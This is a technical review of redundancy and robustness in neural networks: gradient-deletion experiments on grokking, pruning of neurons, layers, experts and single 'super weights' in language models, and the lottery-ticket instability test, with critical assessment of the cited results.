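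Complete deletion is different because no rescaling can restore a gradient of zero. All 12 single-task runs with f = 1 failed to generalize. This is unsurprising, since under the recipe above the parameters outside the attention matrices would receive no gradient while weight decay kept shrinking them.

### Results with two and three tasks

The multi-task sweep used one seed and a weight decay of 1.0. The times below are averages over the tasks in a run.

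| Share of g⊥ deleted | Two tasks: grokking step | Delay | Three tasks: grokking step | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14,050 | none | 22,400 | none |
| 1% | 18,100 | 29% | 28,400 | 27% |
| 2% | 21,050 | 50% | 36,200 | 62% |
| 3% | 23,400 | 67% | 32,500 | 45% |
| 5% | 36,900 | 163% | 32,000 | 43% |
| 7% | 42,500 | 203% | 50,100 | 124% |
| 10%, 15% and 25% | not within 50,000 | | not within 60,000 | |
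| 50% | 36,850 | 163% | no result | |

With two tasks, the delays get longer with each increase in deletion across the five lower levels. If deletion had no effect, five results would be in increasing order by chance once in 120 times, so the trend is probably real. With three tasks, the delays rise and fall before jumping at 7%.

Surprisingly, training succeeded at 50% deletion even though it failed three times at smaller deletions. Xu contrasts this with the three-task networks, which Xu says never recover when 10% or more of the gradient is deleted.

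### The case for redundant routes

Xu explains the contrast with "redundant center manifolds". In dynamical systems, a center manifold is a surface near a resting point along which motion is slow, with no strong attraction to that point or repulsion from it. Xu uses the term more loosely, for a low-dimensional route that training can take from a memorized solution to one that generalizes. In this report's terms, these routes are alternative solutions.

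The argument is that a network that has memorized its examples can sit near a saddle in the loss landscape. Two tasks need only some of the directions in which the loss falls there, so training could escape through the others. Deleting 10% to 25% of the gradient disrupts the usual route, but the gradient still pulls the network toward it, so the network stays stuck. Deleting 50% changes training so much that the network finds another route. A third task needs most of the directions that this other route would have used, so nothing replaces the usual route when it fails.

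This account has an advantage over the idea that deletion simply does damage, because steadily increasing damage cannot explain a failure at 25% and a success at 50%. More than one route plausibly exists, since networks trained on modular addition are known to learn different methods. The account is also compatible with a fragile finished network, because the redundancy could exist only during training.

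The explanation also leads to two predictions, and Xu reports no test of either. The network that recovers at 50% should follow a different path from the undisturbed one, and perhaps use a different method. Making a three-task network larger should restore its ability to recover.

### Why the comparison does not settle the question

The three-task results stop at 25% deletion, a level at which the two-task network also failed. The decisive comparison would be at 50%, where the two-task network succeeded.

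Even a three-task run with 50% deletion would have been hard to interpret under the same time limit. A run counts as a failure if any task has not reached 90% accuracy by the last step. The limits were 3.6 times the undisturbed grokking time for two tasks and 2.7 times for three. Addition, the slowest of the three tasks, took 25,600 steps without deletion, so it had only 2.3 times its usual time. If deletion had delayed addition by 163%, as it did the recovered two-task network, addition would have taken about 67,000 steps. That is past the limit, so the three-task run would have counted as a failure even if it had recovered just as well.

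The same limits cast doubt on the supposed sudden failure at 10% deletion. Between 5% and 7%, the two-task grokking time rose by 2,800 steps per percentage point. A straight line through these points reaches 50,900 steps at 10%, just past the limit, and the corresponding line for three tasks reaches about 77,000. These two extrapolations prove little, but a gradual delay could easily look like a sudden failure in both networks. Xu interprets the matching thresholds as a sign of a common property of the loss landscape. They could also result from testing both networks at the same deletion levels and ending training soon after the step at which each had grokked with 7% deletion.

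At four of the five deletion levels below 10%, the three-task network has a smaller proportional delay than the two-task network, and at 5% its delay is about a quarter of the two-task delay. It does not look more fragile in this range, although Xu calls three-task training strictly more fragile. In the text, Xu reports an average three-task delay of about 37% at 1% deletion, but the average in the detailed results is 27%, and 37% matches the delay for addition alone.

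Differences between runs could account for much of the pattern. Undisturbed three-task networks took an average of 24,400 steps with one seed, 17,400 with another and 13,100 with a third. This almost twofold difference is larger than any three-task delay in the sweep except the one at 7%. Times differed even between runs with the seed used for the sweep. Addition took 25,600 steps in the undisturbed run of the deletion experiment but 30,500 in the main set of runs, with the same stated weight decay. The result at 50% could reflect a second route or an unusually lucky run, and one run at each deletion level is too few to tell which.

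### A second result at 25% deletion

The sweep found no grokking within 50,000 steps at 25% deletion, but a separate experiment in the same paper contradicts this. Xu projected the two-task gradient toward the main directions at 25% strength and reports that this delayed grokking by 70% to 140%, with results averaged over three seeds. For the seed used in the sweep, grokking moved from step 13,900 to step 23,700.

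The single-task paper defines projection of strength s as g∥ + (1 − s)g⊥. This equals g − s·g⊥, so the two interventions are algebraically the same. The experiments may have differed in some detail, such as the choice of directions or the step at which the intervention began. If they didn't, the outcome at 25% varies enormously between runs with the same seed.

The conflict matters because the case for a second route depends on the failures between 10% and 25% deletion. If the separate test is right, 25% deletion causes a delay of about 70% for this seed, and the 163% delay at 50% could be a larger effect of the same kind, which would leave no recovery to explain.

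Comparing the separate test with the single-task experiments gives better evidence that added tasks increase sensitivity. Deleting 25% delayed the two-task networks by at least 70%, whereas deleting 75% delayed the single-task networks by 20% to 25%. Both experiments used three seeds. But the two-task runs lasted about five times as long, so the altered gradient had more time to affect training, and the method for obtaining the directions may have changed. Neither experiment shows that the difference comes from a loss of alternative routes.

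### Whether a third task uses up the available directions

Xu's account of the third task depends on how many directions the tasks require, but the paper is inconsistent about this number. At a weight decay of 1.0, the average k* was 6.3 for two tasks and 4.3 for three, and three tasks had the lower average at four of the five weight-decay settings. Consistent with these results, Xu writes in one passage that a third task compresses the solution into fewer directions. Elsewhere, however, Xu writes that three tasks need a larger minimum number, and in another passage that the number increases from about 5 to about 7.

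The change in k* does not support this explanation, which could fit either a rise or a fall. A rise could be taken to mean that the tasks have used up more directions, and a fall that they are packed more tightly into fewer. Also, k* does not count the directions left over.

Xu estimated only the most negative curvature at each point, which does not show how many downward directions exist or whether they lead to good solutions. At the strongest weight decay, this curvature reached about −63 for two tasks and between −10 and −19 for three. Two-task networks without weight decay reached about −50 but never generalized.

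Xu also suggests that the tasks compete for capacity, but the two-task measurements show little gradient interference under the sweep's conditions. The similarity between the addition and multiplication gradients was between 0.24 and 0.38, where 1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite, so the two tasks' updates partly helped each other. At a weight decay of 0.5, the similarity ranged from −0.17 to 0.18.

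A third task does not necessarily add as much load as the first two. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026), training several tasks together made the main update directions for the sum of squares more like those for addition, which Xu interprets as reuse of the addition circuit. Likewise, in the linear model in the previous section, a constraint that follows from others uses up no further directions. The first paper in the series, *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (2026), estimated that addition needs 3 to 4 dimensions and multiplication 4 to 6, though the evidence for multiplication was preliminary. If the two tasks used separate sets of directions, they would need 7 to 10 dimensions together. The two-task averages for k*, 5.0 to 8.3, mostly fall below that range, although the two papers may not measure dimension in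 the same way.

### Random noise and filtered gradients in other experiments

Xu concludes that redundancy protects networks against random noise, but the multi-task study did not inject any. The single-task experiments came closer to testing this. Every 50 steps, Xu pushed the weights either in a direction related to the landscape's curvature or in a random direction. The pushes were up to 500 times as long as a gradient step. All 27 runs still generalized, after about as many steps as without the pushes. However, the pushes may not have been much longer than AdamW's ordinary steps. If "gradient step" means the learning rate times the raw gradient, AdamW's steps can also be hundreds of times that length, because it rescales small gradients upward.

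*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) extends the interventions to two other tasks. In one, a network of about 150,000 parameters tracks how deeply parentheses are nested. In the other, SCAN, a network of 1.5 million parameters translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Xu trained each network normally to find its main directions, then retrained it from the same starting weights with various disturbances.

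Both networks still generalized under repeated noise, and the noise may have helped. The parentheses network grokked about 40% sooner. The SCAN network took 8,500 steps, compared with 9,500 to 17,500 for undisturbed runs across three seeds. Xu describes this as a 32% improvement over the fastest undisturbed run, but the improvement calculated from the stated times is about 11%.

A single large push halved the parentheses network's grokking time, but after such a push the SCAN network failed to generalize within its time limit. The larger SCAN network was therefore more brittle here, although the tasks and architectures also differed.

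Suppressing the part of the gradient outside the main directions increased the parentheses network's training time from 2,900 steps to about 4,500. This delay is within the normal variation, since undisturbed runs at the same learning rate took 4,400 and 7,500 steps with other seeds. The SCAN network took 28,500 steps, well beyond its undisturbed range, which supports Xu's view that training can depend on gradients outside the main directions. But neither experiment varied network size on a fixed task, so the results cannot show whether extra parameters reduce that dependence.

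A later paper, *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (Xu, 2026), states the redundancy claim in terms of capacity relative to task complexity. It describes the SCAN network as highly redundant because it has 1.5 million parameters for about 2,000 training examples, or roughly 730 per example. By that count, the parentheses network should be more redundant, with 150,000 parameters for 50 examples, or 3,000 per example, but Xu places it in a less redundant class. The claim needs a measure of task complexity that one can calculate before seeing how the network behaves.

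The same paper separates AdamW's updates into those caused by the gradient and those caused by weight decay. Before grokking, the gradient accounted for 88% to 98% of the squared length of the updates along the leading direction. At grokking, its share fell to between 0.2% and 5%, and weight decay accounted for the rest. Experiments that alter only the gradient therefore leave weight decay, an important influence on the training path, untouched.

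### Damage to the finished networks

The finished multi-task networks appeared extremely fragile. Besides the collapse after a 5% rescaling of Δθ, mentioned earlier, Xu found that accuracy fell to guessing when only the larger half of the entries of Δθ remained, even though they held 99.3% of its squared length. Replacing each matrix of weight changes with an approximation of rank 64, half of its full rank, also failed. Xu concludes that the solution spreads across all the weights and contains no removable redundancy.

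These tests disturb the network more than their descriptions suggest. Let θ be the finished weights and θ₀ the starting weights, so that Δθ = θ − θ₀. Reducing the change by 5% gives

θ₀ + 0.95Δθ = 0.95θ + 0.05θ₀.

The test shrinks the finished weights by 5% and adds back 5% of the random starting weights, which weight decay had erased. If the starting weights were ten times as long as the finished ones, the restored part would be half as long as the finished weights. The harm therefore depends on the relative size of the two sets of weights, which cannot be determined from the 5% figure.

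The pruning test has a similar complication, because removing an entry of Δθ returns that weight to its random starting value, whereas ordinary pruning sets it to zero. The rank test can also make a simple solution look complicated, because subtracting a random starting matrix from a low-rank finished matrix usually produces a change of full rank. Testing whether the networks tolerate damage would require scaling, pruning or approximating the finished weights.

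Xu's later results on the parentheses network were different. Moving the finished weights along the main directions of recent updates barely changed the network's outputs, but removing everything in the attention weights that lay along the two leading directions lowered accuracy by 26 to 62 percentage points. Removing two random directions had no measurable effect, but this is a weak comparison because two random directions contain almost none of the weights' length.

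### Limitations and attempts at replication

Xu acknowledges that the deletion sweep used one seed and one weight-decay value, and that the study covers only two or three arithmetic tasks in networks of about 300,000 parameters. Xu warns that the threshold near 10% could move or become more gradual in larger networks, and that language and image tasks may lack the same low-dimensional paths. Xu also notes that the curvature estimates depend on how the calculation starts and whether it converges.

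The study also never varied the size of the shared network. It compared different numbers of tasks at nearly the same size, so the claim that fewer parameters make training brittle is an extrapolation. The third task, the sum of squares, also differs in structure from the first two, and adding it changes the total loss as well as the capacity left over.

No independent group seems to have published a replication of the deletion sweep. In the closest independent work, *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026), Verma points out that Xu held model size fixed. Verma trained transformers of 0.82 million to 85 million parameters on modular arithmetic, with at least ten seeds for most settings. From 210 runs, Verma estimated that networks begin to generalize reliably within the allotted time when weight decay exceeds about 0.016. The estimates for networks of 0.82 million and 19 million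 parameters were similar, so a 23-fold increase in size did not clearly widen the range of weight decay that worked.

Verma also followed 20 runs for 20,000 passes through the training data and found that 4 did not retain their accuracy, so reaching 90% once does not guarantee that a network will stay there. These results confirm that weight decay strongly influences grokking and show why many seeds are necessary. They do not test whether networks find another solution after part of the gradient is deleted.

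### An experiment that could decide the matter

A decisive experiment would vary the number of tasks and the size of the network independently. One could train networks on either two or three tasks at four widths, with 20 seeds per combination, and delete 0%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the part of the gradient outside the main directions. A third group of networks would have an extra output layer that repeats addition. This layer adds a term to the loss without requiring a new calculation, which helps separate the effect of more tasks from the effect of a different training objective.

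The deletion should act on AdamW's gradient-based update after the rescaling, so that the rescaling cannot undo it. The main directions for each run should cover all the parameters and come from an undisturbed run with the same seed. The experimenter should also record how much of each update the deletion removes. One control would remove an equal share of the update's squared length in random directions, and another would add random noise of the same length as the deleted part. Every run should continue for at least ten times the undisturbed grokking time for its size and set of tasks. Runs that have not finished by then should count as incomplete observations rather than failures, because they may only be delayed.

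If redundant routes explain Xu's result, then across many seeds, two-task networks should fail more often when 10% to 25% of the gradient is deleted than when 50% is. Three-task networks of the same width should recover less often at 50%, and widening them should restore the recovery. Using addition again as the third task should have little effect. The recovered networks should also follow different paths from the undisturbed ones, or solve the arithmetic in a different way. If delays just increase with the amount deleted and nearly all the networks eventually generalize, a second route is not needed to explain the result. If wider networks withstand the deletion but still follow the original path, the protection is more likely to come from spare capacity than from alternative solutions.

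## Removing neurons, layers and single weights from trained networks

Xu's tests of trained networks partly restored the random starting weights, which made the damage hard to interpret. A simpler test is to set part of a trained network to zero and measure how well the rest works. Some networks work almost as well with most of a layer set to zero, while some language models stop producing sentences after losing one weight out of billions.

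### Groups of neurons that carry the same information

The clearest evidence of copied units comes from image classifiers. In the test described earlier, Doimo and colleagues silenced all but a random subset of the neurons in the last hidden layer, which feeds directly into the output. They tried 500 random subsets of each size. The critical size, above which a subset could still classify almost every training image correctly, differed between networks:

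| Network | Images | Neurons in the last hidden layer | Critical subset size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer fully connected network | MNIST digits, odd or even | 512 | about 50 |
| Wide-ResNet-28 | CIFAR-10 | 512 | about 100 |
| Wide-ResNet-28 | CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | about 200 |

Each copy here is a group of neurons. In the CIFAR-10 network, almost any 100 of the layer's 512 neurons can reproduce nearly everything the layer does, so the layer amounts to about five copies. Doimo and colleagues tested this by predicting the whole layer's responses from weighted sums of a subset's responses. Above the critical size, the predictions were almost perfect and the small remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated from neuron to neuron, so two groups differ mainly by independent noise.

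Averaging explains why losing copies of this kind does so little harm. If copies carry the same value plus independent noise, the typical error of their average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of copies. For noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average of 64 copies has a typical error of 0.125. Removing 48 copies leaves 16, whose average has a typical error of 0.25, so losing three quarters of the copies only doubles the error. The excess test error followed this square-root rule only above the critical size. Below it, the error changed faster, because smaller subsets also lacked some features of the images.

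The output layer adds up the neurons' signals, so removing three quarters of the copies shrinks the total to about a quarter. This matters little to a classifier, because it picks the highest score and shrinking all the scores together rarely changes their order. A network that had to output an exact number would need rescaling.

The copies appeared only in networks trained with weight decay to zero training error. One CIFAR-10 network reached zero training error after about 160 passes through the data, and its larger random subsets did so over the next 20 passes. The same design trained without weight decay formed no independent copies. Networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, also formed none. Even the widest of these, with 8,192 neurons in its last hidden layer, misclassified about 8% of its training images.

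Widening only the last layer of a network that was too small for its task did not produce copies either, but widening the intermediate layers did, even with the last layer's width held constant. These results support one part of the claim about surplus, that copies form when the network as a whole has more capacity than its task needs. A harder task can leave no spare capacity for them.

### How much of a layer a task needs

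Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, found a different kind of redundancy in networks trained on ImageNet. They also kept random subsets of the last hidden layer, but they trained a new linear classifier on each subset to classify images from another dataset. In ResNet50, a standard design with 2,048 neurons in that layer, they could keep 90% of the full layer's accuracy after discarding 90% of the neurons for CIFAR-10 and for 37 breeds of pet, 50% for CIFAR-100, and only 20% for 102 kinds of flower.

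A layer has diffused redundancy when nearly any subset of its neurons works, provided the subset is large enough. Narrower layers had less of this redundancy, and a layer with eight neurons needed almost all of them. The networks also lost accuracy mainly in a few categories, so a small average loss can hide a large loss on some kinds of image.

ResNet50 is the same design in which Doimo and colleagues found no copies. The two results are compatible because a layer can be too small to hold two copies of everything ImageNet requires and still have far more neurons than a ten-category task needs. The new classifier also matters because it can use the information in whichever neurons remain, whereas the original output connections rely on particular neurons.

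Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, propose two measures that help to separate these cases. For a typical piece of information about the answer, redundancy is the number of neurons that can each supply it alone, and vulnerability is the number of neurons whose individual loss would destroy it:

redundancy = Σ I(Xᵢ; Y) / I(X; Y)

vulnerability = Σ I(Xᵢ; Y | the other neurons) / I(X; Y).

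Here I(X; Y) is the information that all the neurons together give about the answer Y, and I(Xᵢ; Y) is the information from neuron i alone. The vertical bar means counting only what neuron i adds to the others. Three perfect copies have a redundancy of 3 and a vulnerability of 0. If three neurons turn on at random and the answer is whether an odd number of them are on, no neuron is informative alone but all three are necessary, so redundancy is 0 and vulnerability is 3.

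A network can also be robust without any copies. For example, any two of three points on a straight line determine where the line crosses the vertical axis, so losing one point is harmless even though no point duplicates another. A single point gives no information about the crossing if the slope could be anything. Both measures are 0 in this case.

Gutknecht and colleagues tested the measures on small networks that read handwritten digits, with three layers of five neurons each. A neuron's vulnerability score predicted the damage from removing it, with a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly. Removing a neuron lowered test accuracy by between 2.8% and 16.9% on average. They then trained other networks while silencing one random neuron of a layer at each step, a form of dropout. Removing a neuron from that layer afterward lowered accuracy by less than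 0.3%. The layer was no wider and the intact network was about as accurate, so the added robustness came from how the network used its neurons rather than from extra parameters.

### Deleting layers from language models

A transformer language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Because of skip connections, a layer that receives the list x outputs x + f(x), where f(x) is the layer's contribution. If the layer is deleted, the next layer receives x, which it can still use. In many models the later layers change the list only slightly, which makes them look expendable.

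In early experiments, ShortGPT preserved up to 85% of a model's accuracy after removing 20% to 30% of its layers. The method deletes the layers whose outputs are most similar to their inputs. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that the effect of deleting a layer depends on its position. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most sensible ending for a passage, deleting an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, but deleting a middle or late layer changed little.

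Deleting layers does much more harm to long reasoning. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) deleted layers from Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, two models that write out their reasoning before answering. They tested the models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, allowing between 512 and 8,192 tokens of reasoning. Accuracy normally rises with the number of tokens allowed. Qwen3-8B kept most of this improvement with one layer deleted but lost it with two or three deleted. Deleting a single layer substantially harmed s1.1-7B.

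As Wang and colleagues deleted more layers from Qwen3-8B, its accuracy declined only gradually on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, its accuracy was close to zero once 10% of the layers were gone. In a later test of sampling settings, versions with one layer missing still solved between 43% and 48% of the AIME24 problems on average, so the paper's introduction seems to overstate the effect when it describes a collapse after the loss of one layer.

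The damaged models often repeated the same text in loops. Deleting layers selected by ShortGPT raised the share of Qwen3-8B's answers with long word-for-word loops from 10% to 40% after one deletion and to 100% after two. With one layer missing, a strong penalty on repeated tokens reduced accuracy further, from 48% to 12%. Retraining on worked solutions removed nearly all the loops but did not restore the lost accuracy, so the loops were a symptom of the damage and not the main reason accuracy fell.

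Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, found a similar gap at a higher level of damage. They removed 25% of the layers from several models and retrained what was left on answers that the intact models had written. Llama-3.1-8B recovered about 90% of its original score on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tasks that required it to write a solution, a program or a summary. The gap remained when the retraining problems closely matched the test, as in these results for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems:

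| Model | Intact | 25% of layers removed | Best score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | not stated | 11.3% |

The comparison with multiple-choice tests slightly exaggerates the difference, because a model can score 25% on four-option questions by guessing. If the intact model scores 80%, keeping 90% of that score means scoring 72%. The margin over guessing then falls from 55 points to 47, which is 85% of the original margin and still well above 63%.

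### Why reasoning suffers more

This may be partly because small errors accumulate over a long solution. If damage lowers a model's accuracy on each step from 99.9% to 99%, a one-step answer is hardly affected, but the chance of getting 100 steps right in a row falls from 90% to 37%. A model that corrects its mistakes can do better than this calculation implies, but Wang and colleagues found that s1.1-7B checked its work and revised earlier steps less often after losing layers.

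Accumulated errors cannot be the whole explanation, because Shrestha and colleagues found that accuracy also fell on problems with one-token answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6. Across three model families, removing 25% of the layers reduced average accuracy on these problems from 72.5% to 29%, and retraining raised it only to 51.1%. In a longer problem, one damaged model set up the calculation correctly but then gave 32 × 6 as 364. When Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers from Llama, they found that most could be removed without destroying its ability to summarize text, but that certain middle layers were especially important for arithmetic. The other layers evidently do not duplicate what those middle layers do.

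Removing a different part of the model can produce a different pattern. Many recent language models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a component called a router chooses a few of them for each token. *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (2026) reports what happened when Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, which normally uses eight experts per token in each layer, used fewer:

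| Experts per token | School word problems (GSM8K) | Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Competition problems (AIME25) | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 94.4 | 74.2 | 61.4 | 67.5 |
| 5 | 93.9 | 73.8 | 55.4 | 65.4 |
| 4 | 93.3 | 72.3 | 47.9 | 62.1 |
| 3 | 88.5 | 67.0 | 31.1 | 53.0 |
| 2 | 22.9 | 22.1 | 0.0 | 22.7 |

With half the usual number of experts, the model lost 13.5 points on competition problems but only about one point on school word problems. Both tests require reasoning, so the loss depends on difficulty as well as the type of task. Scores also fell on some less demanding tests, including the harder version of ARC, a multiple-choice science test, where the score dropped from 60.8 to 51.3.

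Deleting experts can harm memory more than reasoning. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) compares five ways of choosing which 10% of the experts to delete from the 122-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The score on GSM8K, a test of math word problems, was 90.9 before deletion and between 85.4 and 90.9 afterward. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, the score fell from 30.2 to between 16.2 and 21.4. A plausible explanation is that many experts take part in arithmetic, while a particular fact may depend on one or two that the model seldom uses. If so, a model with plenty of spare capacity for common tasks can still have almost none for rare ones.

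### Compensation after a part is removed

A part may also seem unimportant because others make up for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this kind of self-repair in language models and illustrates it with a simple circuit. An early component contributes a value of 5, which a later component can read. When the 5 is present, the later component adds nothing. If someone removes the early contribution, the later component adds 5, so the total stays the same.

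An unchanged output does not prove self-repair, however. In another circuit from the same paper, the later component subtracts whatever the early one contributed. The total is 5 − 5 = 0 before the early component is removed and 0 − 0 = 0 after, so the output stays the same because the early component never affected it. The paper reports that both circuits resemble behavior in real language models. Telling them apart requires measuring the later component's contribution as well as the final output.

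Tests that remove one part at a time are misleading when other parts can compensate. If either of two parts can do a job, each seems dispensable when removed alone, but removing both causes a severe failure. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar pattern in several language models. Silencing individual members of a small set of critical neurons had little effect. As more were silenced, performance stayed near normal and then suddenly collapsed. With the whole set silenced, three models with 70 billion parameters scored zero on every task tested. This does not prove that self-repair was involved, because the same pattern would appear if the neurons were partial copies of each other.

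### Single weights that a model cannot lose

In some models, removing a single weight sharply reduces performance. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one weight in Llama-7B to zero. The model's average score on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and it produced gibberish when generating text. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights, some of them larger than the critical one, reduced the average only to 69.2%.

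The damage is even clearer in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among. On a sample of Wikipedia text, Llama-7B's perplexity rose from 5.7 to 1,211. Yu and colleagues called such weights super weights. Most of the models they examined had three or fewer, and Phi-3-mini had six. Larger models had them too, with one in Llama-7B, two in Llama-13B and three in Llama-30B.

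The super weight in Llama-7B is near the beginning of the network. It multiplies an already large signal into an enormous one, which skip connections carry through nearly all the remaining layers. Without the weight, this signal shrinks by 75%, and the model gives more probability to common words and punctuation. When the prompt said that summer is hot and stopped after "winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%, while the damaged model's most likely word was "the", at 9%. Restoring the enormous signal while leaving the weight at zero recovered about 43% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect the model in other ways.

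Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the effect in five models by removing between one and six weights from each. Removing one weight from Mistral-7B reduced its accuracy on a four-option science test from 80.3% to 25.6%, about the level of guessing. Removing two from OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 9.6 to 42,024, but its accuracy on the same test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. As with layer removal, a multiple-choice test can greatly understate the damage to a model's writing.

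Subramanian and colleagues also removed weights from five other models without harming them, and they present this as evidence that not all language models have this weakness. The evidence is weak because they chose those weights by size alone. Yu and colleagues had instead looked for weights that produced extreme signals, and the critical weight in Llama-7B was not its largest. Subramanian and colleagues may therefore have missed super weights in the five models.

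### How a model can survive many losses and still depend on one part

*OMP-MoE* (2026) describes a method that deleted half of the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 3,000. The model still averaged 64.3% on eight tests, more than the 60.7% of Qwen3-4B, a smaller model without experts. But *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that deleting just three particular experts out of the model's 6,144 raised its perplexity to about 60, made its output repetitive and left it unable to reason. The method in *OMP-MoE* chooses which experts to keep, so it presumably kept those three.

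In the company blog post *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) traced the damage to individual weights inside the same three experts. With those weights set to zero, the model became incoherent under highly random sampling and often ended its answer immediately at ordinary settings. Similar tests on three other mixture-of-experts models found no individual weights that were essential. Wesel suggests that most such models spread computation more evenly across experts, but has not tested this by training models in different ways.

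This contrast arises because copies protect only the part of a calculation that they duplicate. Suppose a network averages 1,000 noisy copies of a signal and then multiplies the result by one shared weight. Losing 750 copies doubles the typical error, but setting the shared weight to zero makes the output zero, however many copies the network has.

In language models, the enormous signals seem to have a shared role of this kind. Each attention head, a component that gathers information from other tokens, must divide a total weight of 1 among the tokens it can use. When no token is useful, the head can put most of the weight on a token that contributes little, called an attention sink. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains how a few early layers create sinks by giving certain tokens enormous signals.

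Normalization, which rescales each token's list of numbers to a standard length, then makes those tokens almost identical. Suppose a list has one entry of 1,000 and 99 entries of either 1 or −1. Dividing the list by its length turns the large entry into almost exactly 1 and the others into about 0.001 or −0.001, so any two such lists become nearly the same, whatever their pattern of small entries. If the large entry were 1 instead, every entry would become 0.1 or −0.1 and the pattern would dominate. The enormous signal therefore gives attention heads throughout the network a constant point of reference.

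*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that removing attention sinks entirely made models worse, but moderately weakening the sinks made the models better. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that losing the enormous signal explains part of the damage from removing a super weight, though the signal may do more than create sinks.

How researchers choose what to remove also affects how robust a model appears. If one weight in a 7-billion-weight model is essential, removing 7,000 at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of including it. In nearly every random test, the model would appear to tolerate the loss of 7,000 weights, although losing the essential one could ruin it. Random removal measures tolerance of typical damage, so finding the worst case requires a targeted search.

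The number of parameters does not determine how bad that worst case is. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) compares two image-and-text models, each built around a language model with about 7 billion parameters. Silencing five neurons ruined LLaVA-1.5-7B, while InstructBLIP-vicuna-7B failed only after at least 1,200 were silenced. Training may explain some of these differences. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) supports the view that enormous signals settle in fixed positions because of the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, rather than the network's architecture. If so, a different training method might remove a model's dependence on a few weights without adding parameters, as dropout did for the small digit classifiers.

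## Training pruned networks under different data orders

A trained network can often lose most of its weights and keep its accuracy if training continues for a while after pruning. A network trained from scratch with only the remaining connections usually ends up less accurate. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Gale, Elsen and Hooker, 2019) confirmed this on two large tasks, English-to-German translation and ImageNet image classification. Sparse networks trained from scratch performed worse than networks pruned gradually during training, even when the two had the same connections.

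Surplus weights therefore seem to matter more during training than afterward, possibly because a sparse network has fewer good solutions that training can reach. The random order of its training examples is then more likely to lead it to a poor one.

### Iterative magnitude pruning with rewinding

In 2019 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a dense, randomly initialized network contains a sparse network that can reach full accuracy when trained alone. They called such a network a winning ticket because its connections happen to have favorable starting weights. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, extended their method for finding these networks, which works as follows:

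1. Train the dense network for k steps and save its weights. If k is 0, these are the random starting weights.
2. Continue training to the end.
3. Permanently set to zero the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
4. Rewind the surviving weights to their values at step k, and repeat from step 2 until the network is sparse enough.

A mask records which weights survive. Each round keeps 80% of the weights, so eight rounds leave 16.8% of them. Finding that network takes eight long training runs instead of the one needed for the dense network. For ImageNet, Frankle and colleagues pruned in a single round to save computation. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) describes efficiently finding equally accurate tickets near the start of training as an open problem.

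### The instability test

To measure the effect of data order, Frankle and colleagues made two copies of a network and trained each with a different random order of examples and different random alterations of the images. They then blended the two sets of final weights, W₁ and W₂, in various proportions:

W(α) = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, for 30 values of α between 0 and 1.

Instability is the highest error of any blend minus the average error of the two copies. If the copies have errors of 8% and 9% and the worst blend has an error of 60%, the instability is 51.5 percentage points. Frankle and colleagues averaged nine such comparisons and counted a network as stable if the average was below 2 points.

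The two copies of an unstable network can still be equally good. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and its task is to reproduce the input. The weights (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) are both perfect, but their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), multiplies the input by about 1.56. The curve a × b = 1 still connects the two solutions without error. Frankle and colleagues expected curved paths of this kind to connect all their networks, much as in the theory of connected minima. They tested the narrower condition that both copies reach the same basin, a region where straight lines between solutions also have low error.

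LeNet, a small digit classifier, was stable from the start. For every larger dense network, the worst blends did no better than guessing. Frankle and colleagues then trained a single network before copying it, and measured how much of this training was needed for the copies to end in the same basin. It took about 3% of training for ResNet-20 and 1.5% for VGG-16, both classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs. On ImageNet, it took about 20% for ResNet-50 and 16% for Inception-v3. The CIFAR-10 result did not change when copies made later were given a full-length training run after the split, so that they had as much time to drift apart as copies made at the start.

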